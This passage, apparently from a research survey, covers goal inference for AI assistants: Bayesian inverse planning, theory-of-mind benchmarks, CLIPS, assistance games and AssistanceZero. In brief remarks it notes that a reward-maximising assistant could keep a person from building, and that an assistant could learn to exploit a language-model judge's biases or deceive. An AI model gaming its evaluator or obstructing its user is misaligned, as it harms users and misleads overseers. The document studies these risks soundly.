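| Step-by-step prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Direct prompt | 1.2% | 12.6% |

ReAct and Reflexion are general methods for making a language model reason repeatedly or reflect on its earlier answers. Both raised the model's confidence that the person preferred Chinese food, apparently because the person ended up eating it. The direct prompt also left the right answer less probable than it was at the start.

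A follow-up tested seven language models on ten routes through the same rooms. It compared their answers with those of a hand-written Bayesian model, which assumed that each restaurant was open with probability 0.95 and that the person moved at random 1 per cent of the time. With GPT-4o, LAIP's answers correlated at 0.94 with the Bayesian model's. The simpler prompts produced no significant correlation with the Bayesian model, whichever language model was used. But LAIP was likely to agree with the Bayesian model because both use inverse planning, and the test included no human participants.

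The last study was closer to what an assistant faces. Carol is planning a surprise party and watches what her colleague Alice eats on four occasions. On three of them, illness or a lack of other options leads Alice to eat something she doesn't particularly like. LAIP generated its own hypotheses and lists of possible actions. It gave a combined probability of 37 per cent to two of Alice's real preferences, Thai and Indian food. A direct prompt gave them 5 per cent, and gave 62 per cent to hypotheses that she liked plain or comforting food. LAIP did better because it could represent that a sick person will eat plain food whatever they usually like. However, the study used a single invented story, and a language model played Alice.

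### AutoToM's loop

BIP-ALM and LAIP use a structure that their designers chose. AutoToM has the language model choose it, so that the system can decide for itself whether a question calls for beliefs, goals, or one person's beliefs about another's. It works as follows:

1. The language model extracts the events from the story and arranges them in order.
2. Starting with the last event, it proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might answer the question.
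3. It suggests a few values for each variable, and the program drops the very unlikely ones.
4. The language model estimates each probability in the model, and the program combines them by Bayes' rule.
5. The program scores the result. If the score is too low, it tries adding another variable, such as a goal or a belief, and keeps the one that improves the score most.
6. If that is not enough, it includes the previous event and repeats the process.

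The choice is limited to a menu of 30 structures for each event, all based on earlier cognitive models. The score is

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. For two possible answers, H is 0.693 when each has probability 0.5, and 0 when one is certain. The score therefore rewards confidence and penalizes large models.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model leaves out her actions and goal, so it assigns each answer a probability of 0.5 and has a score of −0.733. Adding her actions and goal raises the probability that she believes the roses are fresh to 0.97, since she is using them to make a beautiful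 bouquet, and raises the score to −0.195.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the language model. In the last column, people specified the structure for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | AutoToM with a hand-specified structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
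| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% | 82.7% |

Choosing the structure automatically thus lowered the score by less than 2 percentage points on average. The system made about 30 calls to the language model per question. Using every event in the story raised the number of calls to 50 and lowered the average score to 78.0 per cent, because irrelevant events caused errors.

These figures come from the paper's February 2025 version. Zhang and colleagues published a newer version at NeurIPS later that year, and its abstract adds that AutoToM outperforms large reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length before answering. Yi and colleagues list AutoToM's score on MMToM-QA as 83.0 per cent instead of 75.5, probably from the newer version. A third-party summary of *AutoToM* gives the newer version's average as 82.4 per cent, compared with 73.9 per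 cent for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

In both versions, each question comes with a short list of answers that always includes the right one. AutoToM proposes its own values for other hidden variables, but these scores do not measure how often it would propose a user's actual goal without such a list.

### Rewarding confidence

AutoToM's score measures how certain a model's answer is, not how well the model explains the person's behaviour, so a wrong model can score well. In the earlier two-goal example, a walker who wants B but has the directions mixed up takes about nine of ten steps to the left. A model with only a goal variable gives A a probability close to 1, so H is close to 0 and the score is about −0.02. In a model that also allows for mixed-up directions, the probability of A levels off at 0.9. H is then 0.325 and, with two hidden variables, the score is −0.365. AutoToM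 would therefore choose the first model, even though it cannot represent the walker's mistake about directions.

Bayesian model comparison usually scores each model by the probability it assigns to the observed behaviour. Here, the two models score about equally, because each assigns the same total probability to nine steps left and one right. This method couldn't identify the walker's mistake either, but it would not penalize a model for allowing for one.

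AutoToM's stopping rule adds to the problem. The system stops adding earlier events to its calculation once the score reaches −0.693. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, that happens when one answer's probability reaches about 67 per cent. The calculation may therefore leave out an early action that contradicts that answer.

The benchmark results suggest that the score usually helps but can also mislead. Removing the step that adds variables lowered the average over all five benchmarks from 80.9 to 76.9 per cent. But on MMToM-QA, a fixed structure with goals, beliefs and observations scored 79.8 per cent, while AutoToM's choices scored 75.5. The same fixed structure scored only 50.8 per cent on MuMA-ToM, against 81.4 for AutoToM's choices, so always using the fullest single-person model is not a solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant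 variable.

### A verified record without a posterior

AutoToM extracts events, tracks what each character has seen, proposes hypotheses and applies Bayes' rule. Its gains over GPT-4o could come from any of these steps. Yi and colleagues built PDDL-MIND to test how much of the gain comes from tracking events.

They wrote a small set of rules for seven actions (moving, opening, closing, grabbing, dropping, asking and telling) in PDDL, the planning language that SIPS also uses. A language model translates the story into a starting state and a list of actions. Ordinary code then carries out the actions one by one, skipping any that are impossible, such as opening a cabinet in another room. After each step, the code records where each person is and what they have seen and heard. The language model reads this record and answers the question in ordinary text, and no part of the system calculates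 a posterior.

| Method, with GPT-4o | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| PDDL-MIND, but the model writes the rules too | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| PDDL-MIND with a list of actions but no verified states | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| PDDL-MIND | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| AutoToM, as Yi and colleagues list it | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

PDDL-MIND outperformed AutoToM with three calls to the language model per question. On MMToM-QA, it scored higher than people do from text (82.5 per cent) but lower than they do with video (93.0 per cent).

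Stronger models also benefited from the record. With a step-by-step prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 93.3 per cent on the belief questions in MMToM-QA but only 51.5 per cent on the goal questions, about the same as guessing. With the record, it scored 89.0 per cent on goals, and its belief score hardly changed. A list of what the person has already seen is especially useful for inferring goals, because the objects they passed over are evidence of what they don't want.

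The record of changes in the world has to be reliable. Discrete World Models, an earlier method in which the language model works out those changes itself, scored 36.0 per cent on MMToM-QA with GPT-4o, well below the step-by-step prompt.

These results depend on rules that people wrote after studying the kind of story in the benchmarks. Yi and colleagues excluded the examples they had used to design the rules and prompts, but they acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect how well the rules match the tests. Most of the stories are also computer-generated from a few event types, and an assistant working in a spreadsheet would need a much longer list of actions. When GPT-4o wrote the rules instead, the score on MMToM-QA fell by 13 points, which suggests that writing the rules does not yet scale without people, at least with a model from 2024.

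Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining errors by hand. In 13, the record was wrong. In one of these, the language model had classified a kitchen cabinet as a room, so the program could not register that anyone had opened it. In the other 27, including Karen's question, the record was right but the language model reasoned badly. The record showed that Karen had seen the chips and closed the microwave, yet GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

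### Code written by stronger models

Language models can also write the surrounding program. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models wrote and revised whole probabilistic programs, though those programs modeled datasets instead of people. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to write code that would help a weaker one answer theory-of-mind questions.

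The weaker model was GPT-5.4-mini, and the questions came from BigToM, Hi-ToM, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. Each stronger model received 195 questions with answers, wrote a program, tested it on those questions and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then ran each model's final program on all 3,900 questions.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.619 |
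| GPT-5.4-mini, average over 57 programs | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best program (by GPT-5.5) | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a program designed by people | 0.939 |

All 57 programs helped, but often by answering questions without the language model, GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86 per cent of the questions. In another run, which scored 0.879, code or rules answered every question. Programs that relied less on the language model generally did better, with a correlation of 0.72.

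BigToM's questions usually state whether the character noticed a change, and the answer follows from that, so the programs GPT-5.5 wrote got every question right with simple rules. This is evidence that the benchmark is predictable, and a user's requests would rarely be so regular. The starting score was also suspiciously low. On its own, GPT-5.4-mini scored 50 per cent on BigToM, although the older GPT-4o had scored 82 per cent in the AutoToM tests, so some of the improvement probably came from fixing problems with the plain prompt.

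The remaining errors were on questions that are hard to answer with simple rules. For the eight strongest programs, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from nearly 100 per cent on questions about where an object really is to 70 per cent on questions about beliefs nested four deep. On MMToM-QA, the lowest scores were on questions about goals, at 68 per cent for the hardest type. Qian and colleagues think that deep nesting and goal inference will need a more explicit way of tracking beliefs. They sorted the programs' methods into twelve techniques, none of which computes a posterior over goals, though the programs may have used some rules to weigh evidence in a similar way.

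Extra structure can also lower a strong model's score. Gemini-3.5-flash, a Google model, scored 0.761 on its own, and similar programs raised this to 0.871 on average. Almost all of that gain came from BigToM. In 9 of 20 comparisons, the program lowered Gemini's score, mostly on benchmarks where Gemini already did well.

### What Bayes' rule adds

The goal questions in MMToM-QA offer the best comparison between systems that compute a posterior and those that don't. The systems used different language models, and only some had information from the video, so small differences in score mean little.

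| System | Explicit posterior? | Goal questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | No | 32% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | No | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step-by-step prompt | No | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, unadjusted likelihoods | Yes | 60% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o (February 2025) | Yes | 62% |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | Yes | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, adjusted likelihoods | Yes | 77% |
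| GPT-4o with a verified record | No | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a verified record | No | 89% |

Every system with a posterior did better than the plain prompts, and the two systems with a verified record did better still. On this benchmark, an accurate account of events therefore seems to matter more than an explicit posterior. The posterior could still be useful, because none of these studies gave an inverse planner the verified record. AutoToM's tests removed several parts of the system one at a time but always kept Bayes' rule.

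The most direct test, in the LAIP paper, compared computing the posterior in code with having the language model compute it from the same priors and likelihoods. Using code made no difference for GPT-4o but significantly helped two weaker models, Mixtral and Gemma 2. A capable model can apparently do the arithmetic for 20 hypotheses, so the gain from using code is mainly reliability. Both versions used Bayes' rule, so the test doesn't measure whether using the rule itself helps.

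Breaking the problem into likelihoods may help more than the arithmetic does. On the goal questions where the search has changed the person's beliefs, GPT-4 with a direct prompt scored 2.7 per cent, or 2 questions out of 75, which means it made the same mistake nearly every time. Within LAIP, the same model scored 80.4 per cent, compared with 65.0 per cent for people working from the text. LAIP has the model judge what someone who wanted chips would do on seeing them, rather than what Karen wants. Suppose someone who wants chips would close the microwave without taking them 2 per cent of the time, and someone who wants the remote control would do so 90 per cent of the time. With equal priors, the posterior for the remote control is 0.9 / 0.92, or 0.98.

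So inverse planning may be able to correct some of the 27 reasoning errors that remained with PDDL-MIND's record, depending on how the system obtains the likelihoods. LAIP had the language model reason about the person's choices before giving a number. The 405-billion-parameter model's unadjusted probabilities came straight from the network, and on the same type of question they gave the wrong answer four times out of five. However, LAIP scored only 47 per cent when the person had a false belief, compared with 68 per cent for BIP-ALM.

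Computing a posterior seems to help less with questions about nested beliefs. SimToM, a prompting method that has the language model first set out what a character knows, scored 71.0 per cent on Hi-ToM with GPT-4o. AutoToM, which computes a posterior, scored 72.5 per cent on the same 200 questions, a difference of three answers. But SimToM scored only 26 per cent on the goal questions in MMToM-QA. Questions about nested beliefs largely require keeping track of who saw what, whereas inferring a goal requires weighing how well each candidate goal explains what someone did.

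### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A correct answer gets the same benchmark score whether the system gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. An assistant that uses those probabilities to decide when to ask the user a question needs them to be well calibrated, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

The system was overconfident on at least one type of question. With two candidate goals, the answer it chooses always has a posterior probability of at least 0.5. The unadjusted 405-billion-parameter model was right 21 per cent of the time on goal questions with changed beliefs, so its average confidence on those questions was at least 29 percentage points too high. In such cases, a user would usually get confident help with the wrong goal.

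Small errors can also accumulate over a long sequence of actions. Suppose a language model overestimates the probability of each action by 20 per cent under one of two equally plausible goals. The videos in MMToM-QA average about 36 actions. Over that many, the error multiplies the odds by 1.2³⁶, or about 700, and pushes the posterior for the favoured goal above 0.99 without any real evidence. Hand-written models of humans have the same weakness, but their errors come from a rule that a designer can examine, while a language model's errors may change with the wording of the story.

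One of AutoToM's worked examples shows how a correct answer can come with a doubtful probability. Mark, looking for a salmon, has opened the stove and four cabinets without finding it and is about to open the microwave. Asked whether Mark thinks the salmon is in the microwave, AutoToM gives "inside" a probability of 0.998, based on this last action alone. The benchmark counts this answer as correct. But a person searching one place after another may only think that the salmon could be there, and the same reasoning would imply that Mark was sure about each of the previous five places before he opened it.

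LAIP has a different problem in open-ended settings, where a person's action may not match any on its list. LAIP therefore computes a weight from how similar the wording is. But similarly worded sentences can be evidence for different goals, such as "she ordered the curry" and "she cancelled the curry". Zhang and colleagues report a related difficulty in AutoToM, whose likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are alike. A user's possible goals will often be alike, such as shortening a report for a manager or for a client.

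The NeurIPS version of AutoToM reports that its confidence estimates resemble people's. People can also be wrong about goals, so to check calibration, researchers would have to collect many cases where they know the person's goal, group them by the system's confidence, and see how often the system was right in each group. They could then correct the likelihoods, much as extra training corrected those of the 405-billion-parameter model. The correction would hold only for behaviour like that in the sample.

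Hybrids are easier to inspect than a language model alone, but harder to inspect than a hand-written planner. An engineer can read AutoToM's variables, hypotheses and probabilities, change a prior, and see which number led to a bad answer. In Mark's case, the suspect number is the likelihood of opening the microwave. The engineer cannot see why the language model assigned that likelihood, or predict what it will assign in a slightly different kitchen. In PDDL-MIND, the engineer can check every rule behind the record of events, but cannot inspect how the language model infers the person's goal from that record.

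## Assistants that infer a goal and act on it

The systems in the benchmark tests only had to answer questions about characters. An assistant also has to act on the goal it infers, and pursuing the wrong one can leave the user worse off than no help would. Assistance games treat inferring the goal and acting on it as a single problem.

### The assistance game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define this two-player game by these parts:

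- the states s of the environment, and the actions open to each player;
- reward parameters θ, which describe the goal and which only the human can see (in a programming task, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass);
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive after every step, where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the assistant's;
- a discount factor γ, and a distribution from which the first state and θ are drawn.

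The players try to maximize the expected total discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]. The reward depends on the real goal, not on anyone's rating, so an assistant gets no reward for merely seeming helpful.

In the full game, each player's best action depends on what the other expects. For example, a person might carry one plate to the table mainly to show the assistant what kind of help they want. Fixing a human model removes this circularity. Once a rule πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) gives the probability of each human action, the assistant can model the person as part of the environment. Its problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process in which the goal is hidden, and its posterior contains everything it has learned about that goal.

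Suppose, in the earlier two-goal example, that helping with the right goal saves the person 4 minutes, helping with the wrong one wastes 10, and answering a question takes 1. With a posterior of 0.88 for A, helping with A at once saves 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 10, or 2.3 minutes on average, while asking first saves 3. With a posterior of 0.98, helping at once saves 3.7 minutes on average, so the assistant should go ahead. The two options break even at a posterior of about 0.93. This threshold follows from the rewards, so the assistant needs no separate rule about when to ask. But if the human model has the wrong β and the correct posterior is 0.73, going ahead saves only 0.2 minutes on average.

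Solving such problems exactly is intractable in general, as the complexity results showed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a version in which the two players meet repeatedly and learn from the rewards. With ten goals and ten actions each, the players have 10²⁰ pairs of strategies to choose from. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that run in time polynomial in the number of goals and whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Even polynomial running time is impractical when the number of goals is astronomical.

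### CLIPS

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) tackles small assistance games with nearly every part written out. It extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search to a person who both acts and speaks. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, whose first author is Tan Zhi-Xuan, model that person as follows:

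1. The person has a goal and works out a joint plan for both players. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each pair of actions.
2. At each step they may speak. If they do, they pick a few important actions from the next part of the plan, such as handing over a blue key, and these form a command.
3. They put the command into ordinary words. A language model, prompted with examples of commands and matching sentences, supplies the probability of the sentence given the command.

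The program scores each goal by multiplying the goal's prior probability by the probability of the person's actions and the probability of their words. It calculates the probability of the words by summing over all the commands that could have produced them. Tan and colleagues used older language models without assistant training because their probabilities were more spread out.

CLIPS also has to leave its own actions out of the evidence. Under the joint plan, an assistant's inactivity suggests that the person doesn't need help. If CLIPS treated its own inactivity as part of the person's plan, it could conclude that the person's goal was one they could reach alone, and keep doing nothing.

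The earlier example of three plates and a request for forks and knives is one of the problems used to test CLIPS. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the plates and the words each contribute to the inference. All four goals have a prior of 0.25.

| Goal | Chance of the actions so far | Chance of the words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for three | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.88 |
| Dinner for four | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.11 |
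| Soup for three | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Soup for four | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Dinner for three would be only as likely as dinner for four given the words alone, and no more likely than soup for three given the plates alone.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of reaching the goal after that action, averaged over the possible goals according to their posterior probabilities. Three forks and three knives are useful for either dinner, so the assistant can fetch them before it knows whether a fourth guest is coming. In a similar problem, a person asks for a red door to be unlocked when there are two red doors, and CLIPS picks the one that leads to both gems the person might want.

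Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player version of Doors, Keys & Gems, with four possible gems, and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images. "Correct help" is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were among the best choices.

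| Method | Probability of the true goal (gems) | Correct help (gems) | Probability of the true goal (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | not tested |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | not tested |

The human figures come from 100 people who each judged 15 of the gem problems. Their average ratings correlated with CLIPS's answers at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the kind of help to give. GPT-4V's answers correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.1, and its probability for the true gem was barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. It answered each problem once, from the rules and the last frame of the animation. This is a weak baseline by now, so its results are little evidence of how current models would perform.

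Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) later tested the same ability in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, using two prompting methods on 400 episodes from the text benchmark HandMeThat. In each episode, a person does some housework and then makes a vague request, such as for "the dusty one". With GPT-5, both methods found the right object 81 to 83 per cent of the time when the request was literal. This fell to 18 per cent when the model had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, and to 7 or 8 per cent at the two hardest levels. Some of the hardest requests have no single right reading, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues did not run CLIPS on these episodes, but they suggest that Bayesian methods are hard to apply to open-ended instructions because someone has to specify the possible goals by hand.

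That limit applies to CLIPS, which works through every goal in turn. The evidence for its helpfulness is also somewhat circular, because it was tested with a simulated person who mostly followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. In those tests, its plans were 1.3 to 1.7 times shorter than those of the methods it was compared with. The 100 people judged what the assistant should do but never received its help.

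CLIPS never asks questions, either. To keep planning manageable, it assumes that the goal will be known after the current step. Under that assumption, spending a minute on a question is always a waste, because the answer will soon be known anyway. In the earlier example, CLIPS would help immediately at 0.88, although asking was better. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 proposal schedules papers for eighteen months into the project, on planning that values information correctly and on assistants that ask targeted questions.

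### Goals the person cannot get across

CLIPS assumes the person plans with a helper in mind. Ordinary inverse planning assumes the person acts as if alone, which can leave them unable to correct the assistant at all. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. For shape X, the next block has to go at the side. Shape Y needs one more block at the side and one on top, in either order.

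Suppose the robot's prior for X is 0.25, and the person wants X and puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational person who wants X always does this, and one who wants Y does it half the time, so the posterior for X is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 0.4. The robot still considers Y more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot adds the side block, and the result is again Y. No choice of β helps, because the posterior after a side block can't exceed 0.4, the value for a perfectly rational person. The same thing happens whenever the prior for X is below one third.

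The remedy is to model the person as knowing that the robot is watching. Someone who wanted Y would put their block on top, since nobody could mistake that for X. A block at the side therefore signals X, even though it fits both shapes equally well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy in a class of games where goals and actions can be matched in this way.

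Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only on the block example. The method also depends on the person sending signals. Someone who wants Y and pays no attention to the robot will put the block at the side half the time and then get X. They reply that the robot at least leaves the person some way to get any shape they want, which the literal version does not. That seems right for a person who has time to learn how the robot reacts, but less so for a first encounter.

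### AssistanceZero

None of these methods could list every possible goal in Minecraft, a game in which players build with cubic blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues made an assistance game from a simplified version with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from an outline that only they can see, and the assistant watches and helps without being told anything. The houses come from a collection that people built in an earlier study. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each place in it can hold one of ten kinds of block (including air). A player has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each incorrect block loses 1.

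Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. It failed because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The score was also very noisy because it included the points the person earned. The best of many tuned versions counted only the assistant's own points and added an incentive to place the right kind of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that counting only the assistant's points could be dangerous, since an assistant could then gain by keeping the person from building.

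AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result and value of each move, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore has a network with four outputs, all calculated from the history of the game so far:

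- which action the assistant should take;
- how many points are still to come;
- which kind of block the finished house has at each place;
- what the person will do next.

The search tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the fourth output, scores both against the predicted house, and repeats the process for many steps ahead. The program trains by playing with a simulated person for about 8 million steps. After each batch of games, it adjusts the network so that its action choices move closer to the search's, and its predictions move closer to the real house and the person's actual moves.

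The table shows the results on 1,000 games with new houses, with an imitation network playing the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The assistant thus built about a quarter of the house and saved the person 42 actions. A version of the network that received only the current state of the building, without its history, contributed nothing, which suggests that the assistant uses the person's earlier actions. Switching off the search after training did not change the results, so the search is useful mainly for training the network.

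### Is this still Bayesian inference?

AssistanceZero trains a network to predict hidden goals from histories, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The network does best by outputting the posterior, even though it never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. If training worked perfectly, its prediction for each place would match the result of Bayes' rule, with the training houses as the prior and the simulated person as the human model. Both assumptions are in the training data instead of in a formula, and if either is wrong, the learned posterior will be wrong in the same way.

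The network also handles 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals by simplifying what it represents. It outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 places, or 11,000 numbers, and treats the places as independent. Suppose a house is equally likely to be all wood or all stone. The network can correctly give each wall block a 0.5 probability of being wood, but treating the blocks as independent implies that ten of them will all match only 0.2 per cent of the time. The network can limit the effect of this error by revising its predictions for all the other blocks as soon as the person places one wooden block. The error would matter more for an assistant that had to commit to a whole design at once or describe the alternatives to the user.

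### Eight models of a Minecraft player

What the assistant learns depends on the simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, and the one trained with PPO is close to a Boltzmann-rational player. Three are neural networks that imitate recordings of five people over 18 games, half of which included an expert human helper. The last three each combine one of these networks with a search for high-scoring moves, similar to the mixture of habit and planning described earlier. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actual moves, so lower is better.

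| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (near-Boltzmann) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 30% |
| Imitation, games with a helper | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search, solo games | 2.18 | 66% |
| Imitation with search, games with a helper | 2.25 | 74% |
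| Imitation with search, all games | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 12.23 means that the near-Boltzmann model typically gave a person's next move a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Assigning equal probability to 20,000 actions would score better, at 9.9. The imitation network's 1.89 corresponds to a probability of about 15 per cent. The near-Boltzmann model scored badly because it put so much probability on the efficient move that it left almost none for ordinary human moves.

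With pure imitation, small errors add up over a long game, and the imitators built far more slowly than people. Adding search made them slightly less accurate on single moves but brought their pace close to that of people. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. The assistants trained with imitation plus search did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximizing models did worst.

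This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of human model matters for an assistant. It counts against the Boltzmann planner at the centre of CLIPS, although in CLIPS's small puzzles much of the information came from the person's words. It is also encouraging that 18 recorded games were enough for a useful model, though a single kind of task in a small world probably needs far fewer recordings than the range of things people do with a computer.

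### The study with people

For the final test, Laidlaw and colleagues used the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the last model in the table. Sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying orders, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. They did not know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

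The comparison is hard to interpret because the rival assistant was weak. Laidlaw and colleagues designed its training to resemble the early stages of training a language model, so it first learned to predict simulated builders and then to copy the expert helper. But it had only nine games of expert help to copy, whereas developers of language models have vast numbers of examples. The researchers didn't train a version on human ratings, because it is hard to judge whether a single step left or right is helpful. The study shows that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a very large set of goals, but not that the method beats a well-trained alternative.

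### What a learned posterior hides

CLIPS and AssistanceZero make opposite trade-offs.

| | CLIPS | AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | 4 to 12 | More than 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| Human model | Boltzmann planner, with a language model for speech | Imitation with search, used only in training |
| Posterior | Calculated for each whole goal | Predicted by a network for each place in the grid |
| Changing the prior | Edit a number | Change the training houses and retrain |
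| Language | Yes | No |

If CLIPS fetches the wrong key, an engineer can look up which goal it favoured and whether the person's actions or their words led it to that goal. With AssistanceZero, the engineer can still see the predicted house, which is more than most neural networks show. But if the network wrongly predicts a stone roof, the engineer has no likelihood to check to find out which of the person's moves led to the mistake.

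The predicted house may not explain the assistant's actions either. With the search switched off, the network chooses actions through a separate output that need not agree with the prediction, so the assistant could place wood where it predicts stone. A designer who wants to use the prediction as an explanation, or as a signal for when to stop, would have to keep the search running or check the two outputs against each other. Search at a modest depth ran in real time on an ordinary graphics card, so keeping it running need not take much compute in a world this small.

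### A robot and its partner's hidden target

In a very small-scale test outside simulation, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026, *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*) had a person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how the structure should look from their own side and could not see the other's picture. This differs slightly from an assistance game, because the robot has part of the goal too.

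The robot kept an explicit probability for each of four pictures the participant might have. For each picture, a language model listed what a person with that picture would plausibly do and compared the list with what the participant had done. The robot used the result in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A language model also planned the robot's moves and talked with the participant, and ordinary code rejected physically impossible moves.

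Five graduate students worked with this robot, with a version that did no goal inference, and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The robot needed 5.2 steps on average with goal inference and 6.4 without it. Participants' average trust rose from 68.6 beforehand to 84.9 after working with the robot that inferred goals and 81.1 after working with the version that didn't. With only five people, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The robot also updated its probabilities only twice per task, so inference had little opportunity to help.

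The reinforcement-learning policy did much worse. Four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration, and trust fell to 57.1. Yet in simulation, two copies of that policy had finished every task in an average of 5 steps. When one copy was paired with the language-model planner instead, they failed all ten times. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in the cooking game.

### Training language models in assistance games

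Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how to train a language model the same way. The messages in a conversation are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state. The hidden goal is a task description taken from a large collection. A second language model plays the person, perhaps after extra training on real conversations. A third, which can see the task description, judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For coding, a set of hidden tests could replace the judge.

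This training would encourage an assistant to ask questions, because it scores well only if it finds out what the task is. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect less deception, since misleading the simulated person would not mislead a judge that has been given the goal. That argument is weaker here than in Minecraft, where the score counts correct blocks, because a language model judge has biases that an assistant could learn to exploit. Hidden tests are harder to exploit, but they cover only what their author thought to test.

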